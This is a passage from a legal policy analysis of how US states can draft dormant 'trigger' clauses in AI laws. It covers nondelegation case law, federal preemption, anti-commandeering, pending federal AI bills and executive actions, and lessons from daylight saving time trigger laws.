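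The trial court never ruled on the two claims. Both sides agreed to end the case, and Perry dismissed it on June 27, 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *EMW Women's Surgical Center v. Cameron*. The case therefore does not settle whether a trigger law violates section 60.

Two separate opinions suggest how the justices might have divided. Justice Nickell thought the ban was ordinary contingent legislation because its terms were complete when the legislature passed it. He contrasted it with *Dawson v. Hamilton*, a 1958 decision in which Kentucky's highest court rejected a law adopting time standards that a federal agency had yet to set. Justice Bisig, joined by Justice Keller, wrote that the delegation objections raised "valid questions". Nickell's view seems more persuasive, since the US Supreme Court was ruling on Mississippi's law and did not approve anything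 Kentucky had done. A Kentucky AI law would still be safer if its trigger were the enactment of a federal statute and its text avoided words like "approve" and "authorize".

### Can a state adopt another government's future rules?

Dynamic incorporation is harder to defend than a law that waits for an event, as a Washington drug case shows. Under a state statute, any drug the federal government listed as a controlled substance became controlled in Washington thirty days later, unless the state pharmacy board objected. In June 1975 a federal order added Valium, and the board did not object. The board told prosecutors about the change the following April, and two months later the state charged a man with possessing Valium.

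In *State v. Dougall* (1977), the Washington Supreme Court rejected the charge because the legislature had let the federal government decide what would be a crime in Washington, and because ordinary people had no fair way to learn of the change. The prosecutor admitted he could not say whether aspirin was a controlled substance without searching the latest Federal Register. An AI law would raise the same delegation problem, but notice would be a smaller problem because large developers have lawyers who follow federal rules.

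The 1989 nursing-home case shows where Washington draws the line. In that case, a federal decision made part of a state law lapse, but no federal rule replaced it until the state acted, whereas in the Valium case the federal decision became the new state law. Under the same distinction, Florida's daylight saving clause would be fairly safe even under Kentucky's *Dawson* decision, because Florida's legislature chose permanent daylight saving time itself and is only waiting for permission. Kentucky had agreed to follow whatever time a federal agency chose.

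Other states have applied the rule outside drug law. Postell and May describe a 1978 Arizona decision against a welfare statute that incorporated definitions of fraud from administrative rules that could later change. In 1995, Oklahoma's supreme court struck down a law that tied wages to rates set by the US Department of Labor. Postell and May write that in most states a legislature may adopt an outside standard as it stands on a particular day, but it delegates its power if the outside body can change the standard afterward.

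Judges have disagreed about this kind of drug law. In *State v. Kellogg*, a dissenting judge relied on a 1970 South Dakota decision against such a law, while the majority apparently regarded that decision as an anomaly. States have also found several ways to keep up with federal drug schedules, as their cannabis laws show.

Courts have been more willing to let a state board add drugs to the list after its own inquiry. In 1978 the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals upheld a law that let the state pharmacy board classify new drugs, because the legislature had given the board a policy, standards and a hearing procedure. Minnesota's supreme court upheld a similar power, according to Lexplug's *State v. King*. The Washington Supreme Court was careful not to question the pharmacy board's ordinary rulemaking. A state can therefore follow federal decisions closely if one of its own agencies makes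 each change through a public process.

The process has to exist in practice, though. In *State v. Gallion*, a Utah case, the state charged a man over Demerol, a painkiller the statute did not list. The state said that the attorney general had added it and that a chemist in Provo had the "true list". The trial court dismissed the charge on delegation grounds. An AI agency that designates a federal standard should publish the designation and the exact text of the standard on its website.

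California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, each have their own nondelegation law. In Illinois, a concurring justice wrote in *Coram v. State* (2013) that a state statute incorporating federal law normally covers only the federal law that existed when the statute passed. Silver quotes the passage as the view of the whole court, so a lawyer should check the original before citing it.

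California's supreme court stated much the same rule in *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937) but was more flexible in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), where it allowed a proposed Alhambra ordinance that tied firefighters' pay to the average in the city and county of Los Angeles. The court reasoned that Los Angeles was no more eager than Alhambra to overpay its firefighters, so using the Los Angeles average provided a safeguard against overpayment. A federal AI rule would offer less protection, because a federal agency might want to relax a rule that California wanted to keep strict.

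Article III, section 16 of New York's constitution bars an act from incorporating existing law unless the act includes the text of that law. The RAISE Act sets out its own reporting duty in full and treats compliance with a designated federal rule only as another way to satisfy it. This design is safer than requiring developers to follow "applicable federal reporting rules".

### Can a private body's finding put a law into effect?

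State courts tend to be more suspicious of delegation to private bodies than to the federal government. Postell and May cite a Pennsylvania workers' compensation law that required doctors to rate injuries by the American Medical Association's guidelines. In 2017, the state's supreme court struck down the requirement. The court explained that the legislature could have adopted an existing edition of the guidelines but could not accept later changes "sight unseen".

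An Ohio court had reached a similar result in an 1896 case, which the Washington Supreme Court cited in its Valium decision. A seller's drugs met the standards in the edition of the *United States Pharmacopoeia*, a reference book on drug purity, that was current when Ohio passed its law, but not those in a later edition. The court reversed the seller's conviction because the book's editors could not create a crime. AI evaluators such as METR also revise their tests, so a clause that refers to "METR's current time horizon" would let a private group change the law whenever it changed its method.

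Laws that rely on private standards can survive a nondelegation challenge. Kansas's supreme court struck down a law requiring pharmacists to graduate from privately accredited colleges, but Postell and May note that most states have upheld similar licensing rules. The Texas Supreme Court has the most detailed test, which lists eight factors for judging such laws. It set out the test in 1997, when it ruled against a law that let cotton growers propose zones for eradicating the boll weevil, an insect pest, and charge other growers for the work. The table applies the eight factors to an AI evaluator whose score would put state duties into effect.

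| What a Texas court considers | How an AI evaluator might fare | What the legislature can do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a state body can review the private decision | Badly, if the score takes effect by itself | Require a state agency to accept or reject the score |
| Whether the people affected have a say | Badly, if the evaluator designs the test alone | Invite public comment on the test |
| Whether the private body applies the rule to individuals | Badly, because it would score particular models | Let the agency decide which companies have duties |
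| Whether it has a conflicting interest | Depends on who pays it and gives it access | Bar payments from developers and require disclosure of other ties |
| Whether it can define crimes or impose criminal penalties | Well, if the penalties are civil | Keep them civil |
| Whether its role is narrow in time and subject | Well, if it runs one test for one purpose | End the role after a few years unless lawmakers renew it |
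| Whether it has special expertise | Well | State the expertise required |
| Whether the legislature has given it enough guidance | Badly, if the law only names the evaluator | Specify the test version, settings and threshold |

The first factor is probably the most useful to a drafter, because meaningful review by a state agency also addresses several of the others. Such review would bring the clause closer to the arrangement the US Supreme Court accepted in 2025, in which a private company advised the commission that made the decisions.

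### How often do these challenges succeed?

Silver gives a very different impression of the doctrine than Postell and May do. He finds that since 1957 every state supreme court has at least acknowledged limits on giving state power to outsiders, such as private groups or other governments. He cites an estimate that state courts invalidate about ten statutes a year on nondelegation grounds, or one per state every five years. That rate is low but much higher than the federal rate. He also finds that the tests courts announce do not reliably predict who wins.

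Postell and May call strong state nondelegation doctrines a myth. They find a fairly robust doctrine in only ten states: Alaska, Florida, Kentucky, Michigan, Montana, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Vermont and West Virginia. California, New York and Illinois are not on the list. Even in the ten states, courts rarely use the doctrine to invalidate laws.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Postell and May's list covers only laws that give rulemaking power to state agencies. They treat incorporation of federal rules and delegation to private bodies as separate subjects, and they warn that New York, Texas and Arizona are stricter on some narrower questions than on agency power in general. Their findings are therefore reassuring for a law that lets a state agency decide whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, but much less so for a law that follows future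 federal rules or a private score. Silver's broader survey is the better guide for that second kind of law.

Walters and Ash (2023), in *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?*, used data on all laws passed by state legislatures and all nondelegation decisions by state supreme courts to test whether these rulings change how legislatures write laws. Their best estimate is that the rulings explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in how much legislatures delegate. They also found some evidence that legislatures responded to strict rulings with vaguer language. Vague language would be a bad choice for a trigger clause, because courts that uphold such clauses usually point to the standards in the statute. The study does not measure how likely a particular law is to lose in court.

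### Four AI clauses, from safest to riskiest

The ranking below assumes a state with no unusual constitutional provision and a reasonably careful drafter. A badly written clause of a safer type can be riskier than a well-written clause of a lower-ranked type.

| Clause | Legal risk | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| State duties begin or end when Congress passes a described law | Low | Write every state duty in full |
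| State duties begin when a state agency finds that AI has a stated ability | Low to moderate | Define the ability and require a hearing and written reasons |
| A company can comply by following a designated federal standard | Moderate, or high if later versions count automatically | Designate one dated version at a time |
| State duties begin when a private evaluator reports a stated score | High | Let a state agency make the final decision |

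A state's audit requirements could take effect 180 days after Congress passes a law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents. The state's act would already specify who must hire an auditor and what the auditor must check, so Congress would affect only the timing. A clause requiring "whatever audits Congress may prescribe" would also wait for a federal statute, but it would be dynamic incorporation because Congress would determine what the audits require.

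The pharmacy-board cases are the best model for a law triggered by a state agency's finding about AI capabilities. An AI agency could decide whether a model can break into a specified type of computer network without human help, much as a pharmacy board decides whether a drug is likely to be abused. The statute should list the evidence the agency must consider and let affected companies and residents appeal. It should also avoid open-ended phrases such as "or similar capabilities". Silver describes a 1996 Kentucky decision against a statute that used the phrases "public service information" and "similar information", because they gave the agency no guidance.

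**A designated federal standard.** SB 53 handles the first step well, because a state office has to designate the federal standard by regulation. Problems arise when the federal government changes that standard. If the designation automatically covers the new version, the law resembles the Valium statute. If it covers only the old version, a developer that follows the new federal rule may lose its protection under state law without realizing it.

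The statute should limit each designation to a dated version of the federal rule and require the office to decide whether to designate a new version before that version takes effect, where the federal schedule allows. If the office has not decided by then, developers should return to the state's own reporting rules. That way, the state would never enforce a federal rule that its officials had not examined.

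Developers using the federal route would have little reason to challenge it while it saved them work. The more likely challenger is a company facing a penalty for breaching a later version of the federal standard. Like the man in the Valium case, it could argue that the state had never validly adopted the rule.

A state that wants to require audits when a model reaches a time horizon of 160 hours could rely on reports from METR, a private evaluator. It would be much safer for METR's report to start a sixty-day review by a state agency than to trigger the audits directly. The agency could consider other evidence and reject the score if it gave reasons. If it had to accept every score, a court could treat its review as a formality. The statute should also let the agency use another qualified evaluator, so that the law does not depend on METR continuing to publish.

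All four clauses also need a provision stating what happens if a court strikes down the trigger. The Supreme Court of Kentucky noted that a successful challenge would invalidate the whole abortion ban if the trigger could not be severed from it. Removing only the trigger from an AI law could leave a court to guess whether the duties should begin immediately or never. For an activating trigger, the legislature could set a fixed start date or keep the duties dormant until it acts again. For a yielding trigger, it should provide that the state duties continue.

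## Drafting for federal preemption

A trigger clause can keep a state AI law out of conflict with federal law only while the law is dormant. Once its duties take effect, a court will review them for preemption as it would any other state law. A state cannot override a valid federal ban, so a clause applying an act "notwithstanding any federal law" has no effect.

### What dormancy protects

A dormant law has no legal force yet, so a state can use one to openly declare a policy that differs from a federal rule without breaking that rule. LeClercq contrasts this with two more hostile strategies: suing to overturn the federal law, and quietly passing a law that arguably violates it and hoping to avoid enforcement.

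A trigger protects a state law from preemption best when the trigger event removes a federal obstacle. Florida's move to year-round daylight saving time, for example, takes effect only if Congress allows it, so the conflict with federal law would be gone by then. A state AI law that takes effect when Congress regulates AI lacks this advantage. If a state's audit duty begins 180 days after Congress requires developers to report serious incidents, the nondelegation risk is low, but the federal act that triggers the audits could also preempt them. The drafter should add a second condition, such as a requirement that the federal act not expressly bar state audit requirements. An official can check that by reading the act, though only a court can settle whether the act preempts the audits by implication.

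Passing first also gives a dormant law no priority over a later federal law. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the example of labels on genetically modified food. Connecticut and Maine passed labeling laws in 2013 and 2014 that would take effect if enough other states passed similar ones. Vermont passed a law without that condition. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed an act that barred state labeling rules and set a much weaker federal standard. The act preempted Connecticut's and Maine's laws before any food company had to comply with them.

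### When companies can challenge a dormant law

A federal court will hear a challenge only if the plaintiff faces an actual or imminent injury and the dispute is ripe, meaning it does not depend on events that may never happen. A developer challenging the substance of a dormant law will usually fail both requirements. But dormancy does not fully protect a law from challenge, as a Supreme Court case about nuclear power shows.

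California law barred new nuclear plants until a state commission could find that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. A separate provision required the commission to find that each new plant would have enough storage for its spent fuel. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court decided the challenge to the ban because utilities could not sensibly spend millions planning plants the state might never allow. It declined to decide the challenge to the storage provision because nobody knew whether the commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate.

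The difference was whether the law already affected what companies did. An AI law that makes developers keep test records or hire staff before the trigger event imposes a cost they can sue over right away. If the legislature wants to avoid an early lawsuit, it should give the preparatory work to the state agency and require nothing of companies until shortly before their duties take effect, although this will leave companies less prepared.

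The Court upheld California's ban. Federal law reserves radiation safety to federal regulators, but the state's stated purpose was to avoid the cost of plants with nowhere to send their waste. If Congress reserves one aspect of AI, such as national security, to the federal government, a state law with findings about consumer protection or the cost of cyberattacks to local hospitals will be easier to defend.

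A challenge becomes easier to bring as the start date approaches. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that xAI sued Minnesota on July 29, three days before the state's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images took effect. A company facing a trigger law could sue as soon as an official certifies the triggering event, so the state should expect most lawsuits between certification and the date the first duties begin.

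State courts follow their own rules, and in some states the legislature or governor can ask the supreme court for an advisory opinion. Michigan's constitution allows this after a law is enacted but before its effective date. A dormant law's effective date can come years before its operative date, so Michigan lawmakers who wanted an early answer would have to ask promptly.

### Which duties survive once they begin

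The wording of an express preemption clause can determine whether a state may copy a federal duty. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a Florida woman sued the maker of a failed pacemaker. The federal medical device statute barred state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that Florida could still award damages for breach of a state duty that paralleled a federal one, because the damages gave the company another reason to obey the same rule.

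If Congress put those words in an AI act, a state could probably keep an incident-reporting duty that matched the federal one and enforce it with its own penalty. It would lose a shorter deadline or an audit that Congress had not required. A drafter can prepare for this with a fallback clause that replaces the state's stricter duty with a matching one if Congress bars only different or additional requirements. The matching duty should copy a dated version of the federal text to avoid the dynamic incorporation problem described above.

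The state should also require companies to report to the state itself. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court rejected state-law claims that a company's consultant had lied to the federal Food and Drug Administration, because policing fraud against a federal agency is that agency's job. A company could make a similar argument if California penalized it for an inaccurate report to a federal AI office. New York is in a stronger position because it requires companies to send it copies, and a false copy would also deceive the state.

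A state law that copies a federal duty can still be preempted. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to break the federal rules on registering immigrants. Arizona argued that it was only adding its own penalty to a federal requirement, but the Court held that Congress had occupied the whole field of immigrant registration, so even a matching state rule was invalid. Arizona's law also ruled out probation, which federal law allowed.

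A field preemption argument against state AI laws would be weak today because no federal statute covers frontier AI, but it could become stronger if Congress created a detailed licensing system. The White House already calls AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* quotes this passage and responds that these are reasons for Congress to regulate AI, but not reasons why states cannot. That is right under current law, though the Court gave weight to foreign relations in the Arizona case. A matching state duty should therefore begin only if the federal act leaves room for one.

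The Arizona case also shows how obstacle preemption works. The state had made it a crime for immigrants without work authorization to seek jobs. A company or worker could have obeyed both state and federal rules, but the state law interfered with Congress's decision to penalize employers and not to impose criminal penalties on workers.

State AI audit requirements could similarly be preempted. Suppose Congress requires developers to test their models and deliberately lets them choose between an internal team and an outside auditor. A state law requiring an outside auditor would take away that choice. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court rejected a lawsuit over a car without an airbag on similar grounds, because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to use a mix of safety devices. The federal statute had a savings clause, which preserves some state law, but the Court held that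 the clause did not protect a state rule that obstructed the federal one.

The Court let Arizona keep one disputed provision, at least for a time, that required police to check the immigration status of people they had stopped and suspected of being in the country unlawfully. The federal government had sued before the provision took effect, and the Court would not assume that state courts would interpret it in a way that conflicted with federal law. Drafters of an AI statute can use this reasoning by instructing courts and officials to choose a reading that avoids a federal conflict when the text allows one, though the instruction cannot save a provision that clearly conflicts with federal law.

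### Congress can regulate companies but cannot command states

The anti-commandeering rule comes from a few Supreme Court decisions. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down a federal requirement that states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress directed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court extended the rule to state and local officials, striking down a federal requirement that they run background checks on handgun buyers.

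*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) is the most important of these cases for trigger laws. New Jersey wanted to allow sports betting, but a 1992 federal act barred states from authorizing it. The Court struck down the ban because it saw no real difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. It also explained that preemption is valid only if Congress is using one of its constitutional powers and its law regulates private actors, either by imposing duties on them or by giving them a right to act free of state rules.

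A federal law can pass this test even if it is worded as an order to states. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airline prices and routes. The Court treated it as valid because, in substance, it gave airlines a federal right to operate without those state rules.

The failed 2025 moratorium would have tested this distinction. Under the House version, "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the moratorium strained constitutional limits because it would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with a federal one. Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy* to mean that Congress cannot bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme to regulate the private companies involved.

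That reading may be too strict, since the airline act removed regulation instead of adding it. Supporters of the moratorium could have argued that it gave AI companies a similar right to operate free of state rules. But the airline act was part of a large federal system of aviation regulation, while the moratorium came with no federal AI rules. No court had to decide the question, because the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025.

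*Murphy* gives a state much less help against a bill that regulates developers directly. If Congress requires companies to publish safety frameworks and bars states from adding to that requirement, it is regulating private actors in the ordinary way. *Murphy* does protect a legislature's freedom to pass a law that cannot yet operate.

### From a ten-year ban to a federal floor

The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing AI laws but not from passing them. Hung writes that it cut off even the possibility of new state frameworks, which was true in practice for duties that would begin within ten years. But a state could still have passed a dormant law that would take effect when the ban expired. By the time of the Senate vote, the provision had changed from a direct ban into a condition on federal broadband money.

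In a four-page legislative framework released on March 20, 2026, the administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keep "generally applicable" laws, such as those against fraud. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that existing state laws stay in force unless Congress acts on the framework.

Just Security explains why the framework's two main phrases would be hard to apply. "Undue burden" comes from cases on interstate commerce, in which courts weigh a law's burden against its local benefits. The framework doesn't call for that weighing, so a useful state law could be preempted only because it slowed the adoption of AI. Whether a law is "generally applicable" depends on how one describes it. A law requiring bias audits of hiring software, for example, is specific to AI, but it enforces a general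 rule against discrimination.

A trigger clause should not use phrases like "unduly burdensome." If a state promised to withdraw its "unduly burdensome" AI rules once Congress acted, companies and the state could argue for years over which rules qualified.

The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was more precise. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on the use or deployment of models. Roll Call reports that the draft applied the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers as the state laws, and that violations of its safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, said the draft would preempt a California law requiring summaries of training data. It also said the frontier laws in California,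 New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

A drafter might try to avoid such a ban by attaching state duties to a model's release instead of its development. For example, a state could require a company to publish its safety tests before offering the model to customers there. But the word "federalized" suggests that the sponsors saw disclosure rules like this as regulation of development. Just Security gives a similar example, an audit of training data before a model's release, which a court could treat as regulation of either development or release, so it would be unwise to rely on relabeling alone.

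The three-year limit gives states a better use for a trigger. A state could write audit duties that begin ninety days after a federal ban expires, is repealed or is struck down in court. The clause should also say that extending the ban delays the duties, so that nobody claims they began on the original expiry date. A state law that was in force before the ban might take effect again without a trigger. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana's insolvency law, suspended while a federal bankruptcy act was in force, operated again after Congress repealed the act. A written restart date is still fairer to companies, which may have dismantled their compliance programs during the ban.

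If a federal act lets the state attorney general enforce its standard, the state may also need a small activating trigger. When the act takes effect, the trigger could authorize the attorney general's office to bring those cases and hire technical staff. Otherwise the office might lack the authority or money to use its new power.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, took its audit and transparency-report provisions from the larger draft. Section 9(b) of the Act would have barred "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, savings clauses would have preserved generally applicable law, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and state procurement.

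A federal bar on "new" state obligations is ambiguous when applied to dormant laws. Suppose a state passes an audit law in 2027, Congress bars new obligations in 2028, and the trigger event occurs in 2029. The state would argue that its law predates the bar, while a developer would argue that it had no obligation until 2029. The developer has a reasonable case, because a law that does not yet bind anyone arguably imposes no obligation.

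The wording of a federal exemption can determine whether a dormant state law survives preemption. When Congress displaced state rules on vehicle emissions in 1967, it let California seek permission to keep its own, under a provision covering a state that had "adopted" emission standards before March 30, 1966. An AI act that preserved laws "adopted" by a certain date would probably preserve a dormant law, while one that preserved laws "in effect" might not. A state that hopes for such an exemption therefore has a reason to put at least a basic reporting duty into effect immediately.

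By November the FRONTIER Act had switched to "floor preemption", according to a summary from Trahan's office. State laws more protective than the federal act would stand, and weaker ones would be preempted. The other serious frontier proposals in early December were Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both would also leave stronger state laws in place.

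To allow for a federal floor, a yielding trigger should end a state duty only if the federal duty is at least as strict, or if the federal act expressly preempts the state one. Otherwise the state would give up protections that Congress was willing to leave in place.

Deciding which law is more protective can also be difficult. For example, a state law might cover near misses but allow fifteen days to report them, while a federal law requires reports within three days but only after actual harm. Putting the state's deadline and its list of reportable incidents in separate provisions would make it easier for a court to replace the deadline and keep the list.

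### What the executive branch has done

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, does not override any state law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as a set of instructions to federal agencies and White House officials. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. It also gives tasks to the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, and tells agencies to consider withholding some grants.

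The table gives the progress of each instruction.

| Instruction in the order | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | Established January 9, 2026; the department has since joined a lawsuit in Colorado and filed a brief in Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of onerous state laws | Due March 11, 2026; unpublished in late April |
| Conditions on broadband money | Due March 11, 2026; use of the money still undecided in the fall |
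| FTC policy statement | Proposed in July 2026, almost four months late; still a proposal in late November |
| FCC proceeding on a federal reporting standard | Due ninety days after the Commerce list appears |

The task force filed no lawsuits at first. Baker Botts (2026) attributed this partly to the order's sequence, in which Commerce first identifies laws for the task force to challenge. But the order does not require the Justice Department to wait for Commerce. The department's April complaint against Colorado cited the order's policy statements, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

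In August the department filed a statement of interest in the Minnesota case, a brief that a government can file without being a party. According to Raw Story, the department argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate body part is broader than the federal one and could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. This difference does not put the two laws in conflict unless Congress intended the federal definition to be a limit, because a company can obey both by following the broader rule. The brief also cited the December order, which cannot create a conflict if the federal statute does not.

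This task force is separate from a newer one. In November 2026, the Justice Department created a group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI, according to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the order's Commerce list, broadband conditions and FTC statement were all more than a month late. The Commerce delay also postpones the FCC's deadline, which does not begin until Commerce publishes its list. FedScoop reports that FCC chair Brendan Carr told Congress the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes".

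### What agencies can do without Congress

A president cannot normally preempt state law by order, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas courts follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice. An order can have more force if Congress has given the president power over the subject. The December order cites statutes on telecommunications policy and broadband grants, but none that lets the president set aside state AI laws.

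A valid federal agency regulation can preempt state law, just as a federal statute can, if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The main dispute is whether the FTC and FCC have that power over AI.

The FTC bases its preemption argument on its authority over deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies have led users to expect accurate answers, so a company deceives users if it secretly steers a model toward another goal. On this view, a state law that pushes a company to do so conflicts with federal law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI act as an example and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

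Under the FTC's proposal, a company can avoid deception by telling users clearly what the model is designed to do, so a developer could obey a state law and disclose that it does so. The FTC could still argue that the state law is an obstacle, since some changes to a model's answers are hard to describe fully. That argument might have some force against a law on discriminatory outputs, but it has very little against a duty to report incidents or hire an auditor, because those duties don't change the model's answers.

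Opponents also deny that the FTC has this power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that judging the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment (EFF 2026). A policy statement is also weaker than a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that its drug labels preempted state lawsuits, partly because the agency had not asked for comments on it. The FTC did ask for comments, so that criticism does not apply, but its policy statement is still not binding law.

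The FCC's case for preempting state AI laws depends on a connection between AI and telecommunications. In September 2025, the agency asked about preempting state laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" as part of an inquiry about building communications networks. PYMNTS reports that industry commenters urged it to use section 253 of the Communications Act. That section lets the FCC preempt state rules that prevent companies from providing telecommunications services.

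A state ban on AI tools that manage a phone network might fall under that section, but a duty to audit a frontier model has no obvious connection to it. California's attorney general and 23 others opposed the FCC's inquiry, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). In separate reply comments, the California Attorney General and other states argued that the question went far beyond the FCC's authority and was too vague for states to know which laws were at risk.

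Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* adds that the FCC had never claimed any authority over AI. The agency lost a similar argument in 2019, when a federal appeals court rejected its attempt to block all state net neutrality laws, because the FCC had just given up most of its authority over broadband. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) also found that experts doubted the FCC could block state AI laws, though Carr thought it might be able to.

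These disputes affect how a trigger clause should define a federal event. A yielding trigger that responds to "federal action preempting this act" could let an agency switch off state duties by announcing a legal theory that no court has accepted. The clause should require a federal statute, a final regulation, or a final court judgment against the state duty. A state can keep its duty in force while it sues over an agency regulation it considers unlawful, but only if the clause does not end the duty when the regulation is issued.

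### Could a dormant law count against the state?

A ban on "enforcing" AI laws would not reach a law that is still dormant, because there is nothing to enforce. It is less clear whether a ban on passing AI laws would reach one. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the June draft as prohibiting states from "crafting or enforcing" laws aimed at model development. If the final bill banned enacting such laws, a state could argue under *Murphy* that Congress may not tell a legislature what to pass. The state could probably keep its dormant law, but the law's duties could not take effect while federal preemption lasted.

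A funding condition is more dangerous because it can apply to any enacted law, even a dormant one. The December order tells agencies to consider making discretionary grants conditional on states "not enacting" a conflicting AI law. States that already have one could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it during the grant period.

The order's list of onerous laws covers "existing" state laws and does not require that they be in operation. The order criticizes Colorado's 2024 act, which was more than six months from taking effect when the president signed the order. An agency could treat a law with a fixed effective date differently from one that may never take effect, but the order does not require it to.

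| Federal wording | Does passing a dormant law cause a problem? | Can its duties begin? |
|---|---|---|
| States may not "enforce" AI laws | No | Only after the ban ends |
| States may not craft or enforce laws on model development | Possibly, though *Murphy* makes a ban on passing laws doubtful | Only after the ban ends |
| No "new substantive obligations" on developers | No | Uncertain, because a duty may count as new when it first applies |
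| States may go beyond a federal floor | No | Yes, if the duties are more protective |
| Grants only for states "not enacting" conflicting laws | Yes, if an agency adopts the condition | Yes, unless the state has agreed not to enforce them |

The order would deny states on the Commerce list their "non-deployment" funds, which are what states have left for purposes other than building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) put the remaining broadband money at $21 billion nationwide. A later federal notice on broadband grants did not settle how states could use the non-deployment funds, according to StateScoop, and Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) still described the question as undecided in the fall.

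The administration may not be able to impose these conditions. Congress can attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly, they relate to the purpose of the spending, and they do not coerce the states. An agency needs authority from Congress to add its own. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this during Trump's first term, when the administration tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. One ruled in 2018 that the president could not do so without authorization from Congress, while another upheld some of the grant conditions in 2020. The December order is compatible with either result because it applies the broadband condition only as far as federal law allows and directs agencies to determine whether they may add conditions to other grants.

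This weakens the case for a dormant law in a state that depends heavily on such grants, because the state could lose money over a law that does not yet protect its residents. A law already in force would carry the same risk but give them some protection. Before passing a trigger clause, the legislature should ask its budget staff which discretionary grants the state receives, when they come up for renewal, and whether any now carries an AI condition.

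The legislature should also decide who may promise not to enforce the act. If a governor made that promise in a five-year grant agreement in 2027 and the trigger event occurred in 2028, the state might be unable to enforce the new duties until 2032. One official could block the law before it took effect, perhaps for a grant worth much less than the protection the law would provide. The act can prevent this by requiring the legislature to approve any such agreement. It can also require the state to publish the agreement's end date so that companies know when enforcement could start.

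## What happens while a trigger law waits

Florida's daylight saving act has been dormant since 2018, and Illinois's Medicaid trigger dates from 2013. Other states have passed similar laws on both subjects, and Congress has not yet triggered any of them. Their history shows how much attention Congress pays to dormant state laws and what can go wrong while they wait.

### Daylight saving time since 2018

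After Florida, five states a year adopted laws or resolutions for permanent daylight saving time in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Colorado followed in 2022 and Oklahoma in 2024, bringing the total to the eighteen that LeClercq counts. Texas passed a law in 2025. Axios' *Where U.S. states stand on permanent daylight saving time* (2024) had already counted twenty, partly because it included approval by voters as well as lawmakers. California's voters approved the change in 2018, but its legislature had not passed the law needed to carry it out.

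In March 2022, the Senate passed a federal bill to make daylight saving time permanent by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Sorry time switch foes twice a year clock changing endures into 2023* (2023). The bill died in the House. On July 14, 2026, the House passed a new bill by 308 votes to 117, as Brugger (2026) reported in *House votes to make daylight saving time permanent*.

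The Senate is now the obstacle. ABC News' *Senate skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026) reported in late October that senators were unlikely to act before the end of the year. Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Rounds of South Dakota objected that the sun would rise too late in winter. In early December Senator Rick Scott, who signed Florida's trigger law as governor, was still promising to force a vote, perhaps by attaching the bill to a government funding measure.

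### Did the state laws influence Congress?

The best evidence of influence comes from two senators. Patty Murray cited the state laws in the 2022 debate, and Scott, who had signed a dormant law, later led the federal effort to activate it.

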